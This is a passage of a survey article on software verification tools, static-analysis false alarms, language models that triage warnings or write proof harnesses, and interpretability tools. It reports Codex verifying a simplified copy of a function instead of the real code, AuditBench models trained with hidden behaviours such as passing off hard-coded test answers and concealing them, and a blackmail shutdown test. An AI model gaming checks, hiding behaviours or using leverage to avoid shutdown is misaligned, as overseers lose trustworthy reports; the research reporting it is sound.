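Once a proof was in the repository, the build pipeline ran it on every proposed change. GitHub showed a tick or a cross for each proof next to the results of the other tests. A developer who saw a cross could follow a link to the execution that broke the property and to the source code, marked to show which lines the proof covered. Chong and colleagues thought developers would more readily accept a concrete failing execution than a report that a property no longer held, because the execution resembles a failed test.

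The proofs ran in parallel, and the median one took 88 seconds. Starting the system took 359 seconds on average, so a developer typically waited longer for startup than for the model checker. In some projects, all the proofs still finished before the developers' own tests. Queen Mary University of London reported more than 5,000 verification runs a day in a summary of Chong and colleagues' work that it submitted to a national research assessment.

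### Eighty-three issues, all fixed

One full-time verification engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 functions in nine modules of the library over 24 weeks. They reported 83 issues:

| Cause | High severity | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer | 0 | 14 | 43 | 57 |
| Wrong behaviour | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Integer overflow | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Other memory errors | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
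| Total | 2 | 31 | 50 | 83 |

For each issue, the team wrote a fix by hand and a proof that the fix worked. They sent these to the developers as 24 proposed changes, and the developers accepted all of them. The median time from report to accepted fix was five days. The developers also agreed that a fix with a proof did not need a regression test, which is usually added to catch a bug if it comes back.

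A 100% fix rate is remarkable for a bug-finding tool, but it is mostly due to the specialists' labour. Developers only had to review finished corrections from people they had come to trust. Two members of the verification team became the third and fifth most prolific contributors to the library. Someone who installs CBMC and sends developers its raw output is unlikely to get the same response. According to the table, 60% of the issues were of low severity.

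All these results come from one library and were reported by the team that did the work. Chong and colleagues had no comparison group, and they do not say how many counterexamples came from mistakes in a harness and never reached a developer. The developers wrote contracts, but specialists wrote the harnesses and the fixes. Code closer to the hardware could take even more expertise. To prove that the first code to run in Amazon's data centres uses memory safely, researchers had to extend CBMC, for instance to read the memory layout from the files that control how the program is linked (*Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, 2020).

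Opinions differ on whether 24 weeks is fast. Chong and colleagues report that a new team member verified 1,500 lines of an embedded operating system in a month, while two years earlier an expert had needed two months to verify 700 lines of firmware. *Unlocking the Power of Environment Assumptions for Unit Proofs* (2024) calls the same 24 weeks a long lead time, since many products have a new release every few weeks or months. It also cites Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, for which two engineers produced 27 proofs in 30 weeks. That is more than two person-weeks per proof, compared with less than half a person-week for AWS C Common.

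Chong and colleagues ended by asking who would keep the proofs in step with the code once the verification team had moved on. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial answer. The researchers collected 2,005 proofs from 24 open-source projects that use CBMC or Kani, a related checker for Rust, including 173 proofs from AWS C Common. None reported a broken property when the researchers ran them, so somebody has evidently maintained Amazon's proofs for six years, though the paper doesn't specify whether developers or specialists did it.

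### Proofs that pass for the wrong reason

A stray `assume(index == 0)` in the `get_at_ptr` harness would hide any fault that affects only the later items, just as limiting `n` to 3 hid the error in the four-element array. The proof would pass and GitHub would show a tick. Unlike a false alarm, an assumption that is too strong gives nobody a reason to look at the harness.

Chong and colleagues published all their proofs, so outsiders could look for such errors. Priya and colleagues spent a year moving the proofs to other tools. One was SeaHorn, another model checker, to which they moved all 169 proofs the library had at the time. They found no new bugs in the library itself, which is good evidence for Amazon's work, but they did find several errors in the specifications.

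One error was in the validity function for a byte buffer. The function allowed the buffer's pointer to be null if the length was zero, when it should have required the capacity to be zero. An empty buffer with a capacity of ten bytes but no memory would therefore have counted as valid. The harnesses did not expose the mistake because their other assumptions ensured that the buffer always had memory. In another proof, an assertion ran only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, so it never ran. A third error was in a stub for deleting an entry from a hash table. The stub did not reduce the count of entries, which hid another error in the specification.

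Amazon responded to the report by reviewing its proofs on a large scale, and it found and fixed many similar problems. Its team had relied on code review and on coverage, the share of lines that a proof reaches. Both had missed the assertion that never ran, possibly for several years. Coverage is hard to use as a pass-or-fail test because lines can stay uncovered for good reasons. Priya and colleagues added a check that every assertion is reachable. It raised false alarms where the compiler had duplicated code, which they silenced. But a compiler may also delete an assertion that can never run, so the tool reports deleted code. Too many of these reports are unrelated to the specification for anyone to act on them, and Priya and colleagues left this as an open problem.

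Low coverage can still expose the worst cases. Amusuo and colleagues examined existing proofs for FreeRTOS, an embedded operating system whose engineers probably used Amazon's method. In one proof, an assumption fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value, so the function rejected the packet almost immediately. That proof reached 10.76% of the code it was supposed to verify, and another reached 5.75%.

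Specification errors have not gone away. Kolyakov and colleagues found them in 35 harnesses from ten projects, and 34 of these still passed. One assertion in an encryption library was meant to check that two bytes, `hi` and `lo`, had been combined correctly:

```
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so this compares only `lo` with the result, then combines the outcome of that comparison with the shifted `hi`. If `hi` is 1, the expression is at least 256, which C treats as true, and the assertion passes whatever `*dest` contains. Another harness, meant to verify that a function left some memory unchanged, saved the memory's address instead of its contents and so compared the memory with itself. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and writing specifications in a familiar language doesn't prevent them.

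Thirty-five out of 2,005 is under 2%, but it is a minimum. A language model searched the harnesses for suspicious specifications, and a researcher reviewed what it found, so the count excludes any errors the model missed.

A passing proof can also check less than a reader supposes. The twelve projects using CBMC had 96.9% of its default checks switched on but only 52.8% of the optional ones, and only two checked for memory leaks. The typical proof covered 98% of the code within its reach, but together the proofs for FreeRTOS's network software executed at least one line in only 42% of its functions. For someone packaging a checker, the choice of defaults may matter more than the list of features, because many users will never change the defaults.

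### Language models that read counterexamples

In Junges's interview with CBMC's developers, Michael Tautschnig, a co-author of the Amazon study, calls the counterexample "precise" and "executable". Even so, it may be hard to follow. CBMC's reports have improved since its early days, with a viewer that turns them into web pages and an editor plug-in for stepping through a trace. But Dantas and colleagues write in their survey of ESBMC that interpreting a counterexample still takes expertise, and they suggest that language models could explain it in plain language.

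ESBMC's developers have gone further with ESBMC-AI, which gives a language model the source code, the violated property and the counterexample, and has it propose a corrected program. ESBMC checks the new version, and if it finds another violation, the model tries again. Daniel Kroening describes this division of labour in the interview as guessing and checking, which verification tools have done for years with much weaker guessers.

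ESBMC-AI repaired up to 80% of buffer overflows and invalid pointer accesses. Dantas and colleagues also cite about 41% for errors between parallel threads, but a caption in their survey notes that the original study gives no such figure. The 80% figure comes from the tool's own developers and counts any program that passes the check, even if it passes by doing less than the original. For example, a model could "repair" `get_at_ptr` by making it always return an error, which would prevent bad addresses but also stop callers from ever getting an item. Amazon's postconditions would not catch this, because the harness checks certain facts after the function succeeds but never requires it to succeed.

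A concrete failing case can help a language model much as it helps a person. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) describes a bug planted in a processor design that a language model could not fix from the code alone. Given one failing assertion from a model checker, the language model explained the bug and fixed it without being told where it was. This is a single example from hardware, so it shows only that the extra information can make a difference.

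### Language models that write harnesses

Writing the harness takes most of the human effort, so researchers have tried to automate it. *HarnessLLM* (2026) starts from existing tests for Rust libraries, an approach that Amazon's team had abandoned for C. The system extracted 294 ways of calling a function from 494 tests, with a precision of 94.66%, so about 16 were wrong. It wrote a harness for each in an average of 145 seconds. All the harnesses were correct in form, and they exposed six real memory errors.

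A harness that compiles may still prove nothing about the product's code. In *AutoSOUP*, Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write CBMC harnesses for 57 functions in embedded operating systems. They told it what a good harness should achieve but not how to achieve it. Codex often could not get the real function to compile or the check to finish, and wrote a simpler copy of the function to verify instead.

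Their own system, AutoSOUP, gives the language model small tasks and checks each result with ordinary program analysis. It starts with almost no assumptions, so CBMC reports many violations. For each one, the model proposes a condition on the inputs that would prevent it, and then inspects the places in the program that supply those inputs. If they always satisfy the condition, it becomes an assumption in the harness. If one of them can break it, AutoSOUP reports a bug. NEC's DC2 worked in much the same way, without a language model. The researchers also put 60 known vulnerabilities back into the code to see which ones the harnesses would expose:

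| | AutoSOUP | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|
| Valid harnesses | 93% | 31.6% |
| Known vulnerabilities exposed | 40 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Average time per harness | 130 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average cost per harness | $3.00 | $0.80 |

AutoSOUP and Codex both used GPT-5.3-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may now be smaller. Codex missed 14 vulnerabilities because of a wrong description of the code's surroundings, mostly assumptions so strong that they ruled out the attack. AutoSOUP missed two for that reason. The researchers also found 20 new vulnerabilities by reviewing some of the potential errors that two versions of AutoSOUP reported, 63 from one and 99 from the other. They do not say how many they rejected, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

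AutoSOUP's results depend heavily on the assumptions that the language model adds. CBMC could verify 71% of the checks in an average harness before the model added them, and almost 99% afterwards. On 20 FreeRTOS functions that also had harnesses by human experts, AutoSOUP used 141 assumptions about variables and the experts used 108. Most of AutoSOUP's were simple, such as a pointer that must not be null or a number that must stay below a limit, and an engineer who knows the code could review them quickly. Someone has to review them because the model that proposes an assumption also assesses whether the callers satisfy it, and Amusuo and colleagues consider checking such assumptions automatically an unsolved problem.

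## What developers did with warnings at Coverity's customers, Facebook and Google

Unlike Amazon's developers, who received finished fixes, most users of an analyser get only a warning and have to decide whether to act on it. Coverity, Facebook and Google have each described how their users responded to warnings, and each changed its tools as a result.

### Where Coverity's users stopped believing the tool

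Coverity began selling its static analyser in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports that when more than 30% of warnings were false positives, people ignored the tool and overlooked real bugs among the false reports. They also became quicker to label a complicated report as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false positives below 20% in its established checks. Both figures come from the company's experience, and the paper gives no data to support them.

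Users tended to dismiss the whole tool if roughly the first three reports were false. If reports come in random order, the first three are all false for one user in eight when half of all reports are false, one in 37 when 30% are, and one in 125 when 20% are. A vendor can reduce this risk by listing the reports most likely to be correct first.

Better analysis could not solve the problem completely, because users also rejected true reports. One programmer told Coverity's staff that a use-after-free was harmless because the program did not call `malloc` between the `free` and the use. Another insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. Users who did not understand a report often labelled it false instead of investigating it. The tool reapplied these labels on later runs, so one wrong judgement could keep a real fault hidden, as with Goanna's suppressions.

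Coverity therefore dropped some checks that worked. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Coverity could find these errors without too much difficulty, but they were hard to explain, because users had to repeat the analyser's reasoning in their heads to see that a report was true. Users never see the false reports that a tool removes, so the analysis that removes them needs no explanation, and Coverity could make it very sophisticated. Goanna's makers also used their SMT solver to remove false reports.

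Customers also wanted results to stay the same between versions. At one company the tool found about 2,400 errors, and developers fixed about 1,200 of them. After an upgrade, it reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work and that the old version had missed so many errors. Coverity tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis, including methods that depend on random choices.

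### The same analysis overnight and in code review

Facebook's analyser Infer checks C++, Java and Objective-C code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes its first deployment, on the company's Android code. Infer ran every night. Its makers reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of these issues, although Infer's makers thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target.

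The team then moved Infer to code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change before it enters the shared code. Infer analysed the change and posted its findings alongside the human reviewers' comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false-positive rate were the same. Facebook reported a recent fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer's source code in 2015.

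Developers offered two explanations. The first was the interruption that Huuck had also described, which code review avoids because developers are already thinking about the code. The second was that an overnight issue might have nothing to do with their work, and the person who had caused it might have left the company. A fault in a new change usually concerned the person who had just written it. Speed matters for the same reason, since a comment that arrives after an hour may be too late for the review. Infer takes about 15 minutes on average.

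This comparison was uncontrolled, and the developers saw different faults in the two cases. The overnight run covered the whole app, including old code that had already survived testing and use. The review comments normally covered only faults that the change had introduced, and these may have been more worth fixing. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey that supports this explanation. Developers considered 74% of the issues real problems when the compiler found them in new code, but only 21% when they received a fix for the same kind of issue in existing code. Testing and review had probably caught the worst of the old faults already. So convenience may explain only part of the jump in Infer's fix rate, but a tool maker gains either way by reporting faults as developers introduce them.

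Google had also tried lists. From 2006 it ran FindBugs, a bug finder for Java, every night and put the results on a dashboard that few developers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They fixed 640, or 16%, although they filed bug reports for 44%. Google next showed FindBugs warnings during code review, which was a good time to show them, but this failed too. Developers lost confidence because they did not want to act on many of the warnings, some results arrived late, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different ones. A badly timed tool at Facebook had also failed, despite a fairly low false-alarm rate.

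### Google's button for useless warnings

Google's later platform, Tricorder, runs many small analysers on each change under review. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, judge the analysers by their effective false positives, which are warnings on which the developer takes no action. These include correct warnings that the developer misunderstands and so doesn't fix, but not wrong warnings that lead the developer to change the code anyway, for instance to make it easier to read.

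Every comment from Tricorder has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with the warning. If the analyser supplies a correction, the author can apply it with "Apply fix". Google uses these clicks to calculate a rate for each analyser:

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

If developers click "Not useful" 15 times in a week and request or apply 85 fixes, the rate is 15%. Under the 2015 rules, a rate of 10% or more put the analyser on probation, and its author had to show progress. Above 25%, Google could switch it off immediately. Under the stricter rule stated by 2018, the Tricorder team disabled any analyser above 10% until its authors had improved it.

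Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues say that the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers. The 2015 paper says that Coverity used the same limit, whereas Bessey and colleagues give Coverity's limit as 20%.

In 2014 the rate for Tricorder as a whole was typically around 5%. The formula leaves out warnings that nobody clicked on, so this does not mean that developers acted on 95% of the warnings. If an analyser shows 100 warnings, and developers request 19 fixes, click "Not useful" once and ignore the other 80, its rate is 5%, but 81 of the 100 are effective false positives by Google's own definition. The formula also misses faults that developers fix in their own editors before a reviewer sees them, which can make an analyser look worse than it is. Google could not measure how many warnings developers had seen. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues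 call the clicks a good signal of annoyance, which is a fair description. Facebook's fix rate comes closer to measuring whether developers act on warnings.

The button also lets developers file a bug report against the analyser. One check warned about surplus arguments to a function that inserts values into a message but recognises only the placeholder `%s`. Developers who had written `%d` counted one placeholder and one value, and about once a week somebody wrongly reported that the analyser had made a mistake. The team added to the warning that only `%s` works, and the reports stopped. For another analyser, 75% of the bug reports came from people who had misread its wording. A maker who counts only logically false alarms would miss such problems, although they are usually easy to correct.

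Google also found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it has each check either stop compilation with an error or report its results during code review. A check that stops compilation must have no effective false positives, because one would prevent someone from building correct code. Before enabling such a check, the team fixes every existing instance of the problem in Google's code and sends the fixes to the code's owners for approval. In a survey of people who had received such fixes, 57% were happy to get them and 2% objected.

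### What the low targets cost

A maker who withdraws a noisy check also loses the real faults it finds. The analyser with the 15% rate had 85 clicks in its favour, and once Google disables it, nobody gets those warnings. Coverity accepted such losses too, and typically chose fewer false positives over finding more bugs.

Google largely did without analysis that follows values from one function into another. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues explain that such analysis would have required a very large investment to handle two billion lines of code, and much work to reduce false positives. Google also still had plenty of simple checks to write. Facebook's experience suggests what Google may have missed. In 2017, more than half of the faults that Facebook's developers fixed in several categories, including null pointers and security, spanned more than one function. In the encryption library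 OpenSSL, Infer traced a null pointer along a 61-step path through several levels of function calls. OpenSSL's developers fixed it, along with the 14 other bugs that Facebook reported.

Facebook's researchers were building a tool to prove that a program has no data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. Android developers who were about to convert the News Feed to several threads needed help sooner, so the researchers gave up the proof and built a faster detector that could miss some races but gave reports that developers could act on. Developers fixed more than 2,500 races in the year to March 2018, about half of those reported. That is a lower rate than for Infer's earlier checks, but the developers said they valued the reports because data races are hard to debug. Coverity had dropped similar checks because its customers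 could not understand them, but the News Feed developers had an urgent reason to make the effort.

Developers ignore many of a noisy check's warnings, so withdrawing it may prevent fewer fixes than the number of real bugs it finds would suggest. This argument justifies low targets only if everyone would have ignored the warnings. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, therefore shows more alarms to people willing to read them. Security engineers can see every alarm in the codebase. Ordinary developers get automatic comments only from the most reliable categories, and a security engineer on duty reviews less certain alarms before developers see them. Only about a third of the categories run in code review.

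In six months, Zoncolan's checks on new changes prevented 211 severe faults, and the full list exposed another 122. Facebook also knew of about 11 faults that Zoncolan should have reported but did not. That number is a minimum, because it includes only faults found in another way, such as through a reward programme for outsiders. Facebook would probably have missed many of the 122 faults from the full list if it had kept only the categories that suited code review. Google similarly shows some noisier results in its code-search tool, where dedicated clean-up teams go through them.

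How many false alarms these specialists should accept depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the advertising business of the Chinese company Tencent, which prefers extra alarms to missed bugs. A developer there spends about 10 minutes on each alarm, and a second reviewer spends another 10 on any that the first considers false. In the study's sample, 76% of the alarms were false, so finding each real bug took about 72 minutes of review. At 90% false, which the researchers consider closer to the true rate, it would take more than three hours. That much review could be worthwhile for a fault that exposes customers' data, but hardly for a style problem.

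### Language models that sort the warnings

Several research groups have tried to avoid this trade-off by having a language model read each warning with the surrounding code and decide whether to keep it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that earlier attempts with trained classifiers looked better than they were because information about the test cases had leaked into their evaluation.

Du and colleagues tested several methods on 433 alarms from Tencent, mostly in C and C++. In the best one, LLM4PFA, static analysis extracts the conditions along the path to the reported fault, and the model judges whether the program can follow that path. In *ZeroFalse* (2025), Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues gave models the path that data takes to the fault and rules for that type of fault, and tested them on 58 alerts from real Java projects. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part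 III* (2026), the model writes a harness for the code around a warning, and program analysis, not the model, determines whether the error can occur there. The researchers tried this on 200 warnings about Android device drivers.

| Study and method | False / real | False alarms removed | Real faults discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, plain prompt | 328 / 105 | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| Du and colleagues, LLM4PFA | 328 / 105 | 94–98% | 12–25% |
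| Iranmanesh and colleagues, GPT-5 | 35 / 23 | 91% | none |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 / 23 | 23% | none |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, program analysis decides | 160 / 40 | 49–64% | none |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, GPT-5.5 decides | 160 / 40 | about 73–82% | 28–45% |

With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA left reviewers about 112 alarms to read instead of 433, but it discarded about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and LLM4PFA missed this target with all four models tested. Du and colleagues recommend using it to replace one round of human review, with people still doing some of the checking. They also found that the model's explanations cut the time a person needs to review an alarm from about 10 minutes to 3, even when the explanations contained mistakes. A tool that only explains alarms saves less time than one that deletes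 them, but it doesn't hide any real bugs.

GPT-5's perfect record in *ZeroFalse* covers only 23 real faults. A filter that discards one real fault in ten would still keep all 23 about 9% of the time. The result for program analysis is stronger because it covers 40 faults and held for all four models tested.

Overall accuracy can be very misleading. Program analysis, using a harness from GPT-5.5, judged 71% of the 200 warnings correctly. When GPT-5.5 made the decision itself, accuracy rose by 2 to 5.5 percentage points, but it discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 real bugs. Because 160 of the warnings were false, a filter that dismissed every warning would be 80% accurate, better than either method. Du and colleagues tested an older classifier, LineVul, that scored 76% on Tencent's alarms by dismissing all of them.

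Models are better at identifying false alarms if they can explore the code. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested coding agents, which can open other files and follow up on what they find. On C and C++ alerts too recent to have been in the model's training data, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% for a single prompt. Its precision was also 95.5%, which presumably means that about one in 22 of the warnings it dismissed was real. At that rate, an agent that dismissed 220 warnings would discard about 10 real faults. Those 10 would be 5% of the real faults in a program with 200, but half of them in a program with 20, so anyone choosing a filter also needs to know the share of real faults it discards. Newer models may well discard fewer.

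A filter also needs to fail safely. If the call to the model fails or returns an unreadable answer, *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps the whole batch of warnings, so an outage gives reviewers more work but cannot hide a fault. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that users be able to adjust an analyser's sensitivity and that makers publish a false-positive rate for each rule. Google's trouble with personal settings suggests that everyone on a project should share the same sensitivity setting.

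Increasingly, the developer who receives the warnings is a language model. Models do not get tired of false alarms, but filtering still matters because a model may break working code in response to one, whereas a human who ignores it leaves the code alone. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that followed false alarms too readily. In one benchmark, an analyser flagged a setting that the task required, which makes a server reachable over the network. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The resulting server accepts connections only from its own machine, so the mistake comes to light only after deployment.

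## Interpretability tools in the hands of people who did not build them

A developer who doubts a warning about C code can read the flagged lines or run the program on the failing input. Interpretability tools rarely give their users anything so easy to check. Most of them show which inputs or internal parts of a model contributed to an answer, and users have to decide whether anything is wrong. Before today's tools for language models existed, researchers had begun to study how well people make this judgment.

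### What data scientists overlooked

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had compiled a list of common problems from interviews with six other data scientists, and they built these problems into the data and the questions. Each participant used one of two popular tools. Six had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a user can look at the curve for age alone. Five had SHAP, a package that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

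| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some ages are really the average age, 38, filled in by the researchers | 4 |
| Education appears twice, under two names | 3 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of employer has several names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 |

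Kaur and colleagues scored generously, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. For the third problem, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, and the tools' charts correctly showed a spike at that age. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

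Goanna came with its rules, but the charts had no rule for how income should vary with age. The data scientists had to realise for themselves that people's pay does not suddenly change at exactly age 38.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no more likely to express suspicion about it, and they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready. Everyone had access to a tutorial, yet only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the other charts. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less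 willing to deploy the model. The additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's, so display design makes some difference.

The study shows that people sometimes trust a display they can't interpret. Because every participant had a tool, it can't show whether they would have noticed more or less without one.

The participants also did not know which problems to look for. Suppose a model learns to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, because that hospital treated sicker patients. An explanation that highlights the important parts of the image might reveal this. Adebayo and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training models on data to which they had added false cues. They randomly divided practitioners into two groups and told only one about the possible cues.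 They concluded that explanations can expose a visible cue if the user already knows about it, but that the methods they tested could not reliably expose an unknown one.

This is a serious limitation, because a user who suspects the stamp can cover it and run the model again. CBMC found that `n` = 4 broke the array loop, though nobody had suspected that value. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may help with unknown cues. But the paper proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a high score would not guarantee that a person would spot the cue from the explanation.

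### From a prompt to a graph

Both studies concern older methods, which mostly relate a model's inputs to its output. Newer tools show what happens in between. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a free open-source website, lets anyone look inside several language models and change their internal activity. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), the site held 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations in November 2026. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation for each word or part of a word the model processes.

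Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, so researchers often train a second model to translate the activations into "features", each meant to represent one concept. One common type is the sparse autoencoder. Neuronpedia's Circuit Tracer uses another type, the cross-layer transcoder, to show how features lead to an answer. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, created the method and released the code in May 2025.

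The documentation, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, uses the prompt "The capital of France is" as an example. A user would take it through these steps:

1. The user types the prompt on Neuronpedia, or passes it to the function `attribute` in a Python program.
2. The tool runs the model and estimates how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. It draws the result as an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the lines are contributions.
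3. The user clicks on a feature to see the passages of text that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely.
4. The user picks out the features that seem to matter and groups those with similar roles into "supernodes". For this prompt, there might be one for "France", one for "capital of" and one for "say Paris".
5. The user tests this account by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a supernode and running the model again. If "France" really leads to the answer, weakening it should change the answer.

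The first three steps require no training in the method, and on Neuronpedia they require no installation either. The fourth is much harder. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that even a short prompt can produce a graph with thousands of points. An earlier version of the same work, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced user. It adds that researchers label features inconsistently, partly because a feature for "France" can be hard to tell from one for "capital of". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

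A graph takes two hours of work and explains one answer to one prompt. Writing a CBMC harness can take almost as long, but the harness is reusable and covers many inputs.

The amount of material to read grows quickly as texts get longer. In June 2026, Anthropic researchers wrote that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" because they concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation, which leaves far fewer to read.

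Software can also do some of the grouping. Probe prompting runs the model on a small set of prompts about the relevant concepts and groups features that respond in similar ways. Features in these groups were 2.3 times as consistent in which word activated them most as features grouped by their position in the model's internal space. Consistent groups are easier to read, but their labels can still be wrong.

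### Why a label needs an experiment

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of a misleading label. Asked for the colour of grass in one word, the model answers "Green". Two of the active features look almost the same because both respond to text about green and make words related to green more likely. A user could reasonably label both "green" and conclude that both led to the answer.

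Weakening one of these features changed the answer to "Red", but weakening the other did not change it. The second feature turned out to be about the hexadecimal codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers then asked for the hex value of green, weakening this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

The display would not have warned the user. Goanna could reject the false path through `foo` by deduction alone, because the C language defines what each statement means. No such definition links a feature to the word "green". A person or another model chooses the label after looking at examples, and only an experiment can show whether the feature does what the label suggests. In a joint report on Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare this work to biology, because nobody designed a model's internal mechanisms.

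A contradiction in code rules out every path that contains it, but weakening a feature gives a result only for the prompts the researchers tried. Someone who tested the hex feature only on the question about grass might have dismissed it as irrelevant.

Anthropic's researchers looked for better clues by listing the later features that each feature influences. The hex feature mainly affects features for the digits of colour codes, while the other affects features for naming colours. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

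| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Example passages | 0.457 |
| Example passages and the words each feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Example passages and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first two rows describe roughly what a user sees after clicking on a feature, and the model did little better than chance with that information. The test used only ten groups of deliberately difficult cases, so labels may be more reliable in general. Anthropic also presents the work as preliminary. Even so, it suggests that a tool's display should include what a feature influences, and preferably the result of an experiment.

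The researchers tried the same approach on a safety test in which an assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them led to blackmail when strengthened. The researchers had already suspected that one because it influenced other features related to acting on desperation, while the rest seemed to concern talking about desperation.

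Strengthening a feature can push a model into a state that no real conversation would produce, which is the same problem as a CBMC harness that is too loose. The experiment shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the model would blackmail anyone without the intervention.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more basic source of false alarms. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Spots in its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. Méloux and colleagues point out that common interpretability methods can also give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders and some methods that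 rely on interventions have this problem.

They recommend testing every explanation against a stated alternative and reporting how uncertain it is. For an ordinary user, the tool would have to do this automatically. For example, it could run the same analysis on a random network and show how often it finds an equally convincing explanation there. This would give users something like a C analyser's false-positive rate, which they cannot otherwise estimate.

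### Good tools that did not help the investigator

The makers of an interpretability tool can measure whether it finds something they have planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and a third passes off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They used two methods to train the models not to confess, a milder one and a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

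The investigator was an AI agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

Three of the tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continued text outside the chat format. Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which another AI model wrote a varied set of inputs and the tool returned all the results together.

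| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

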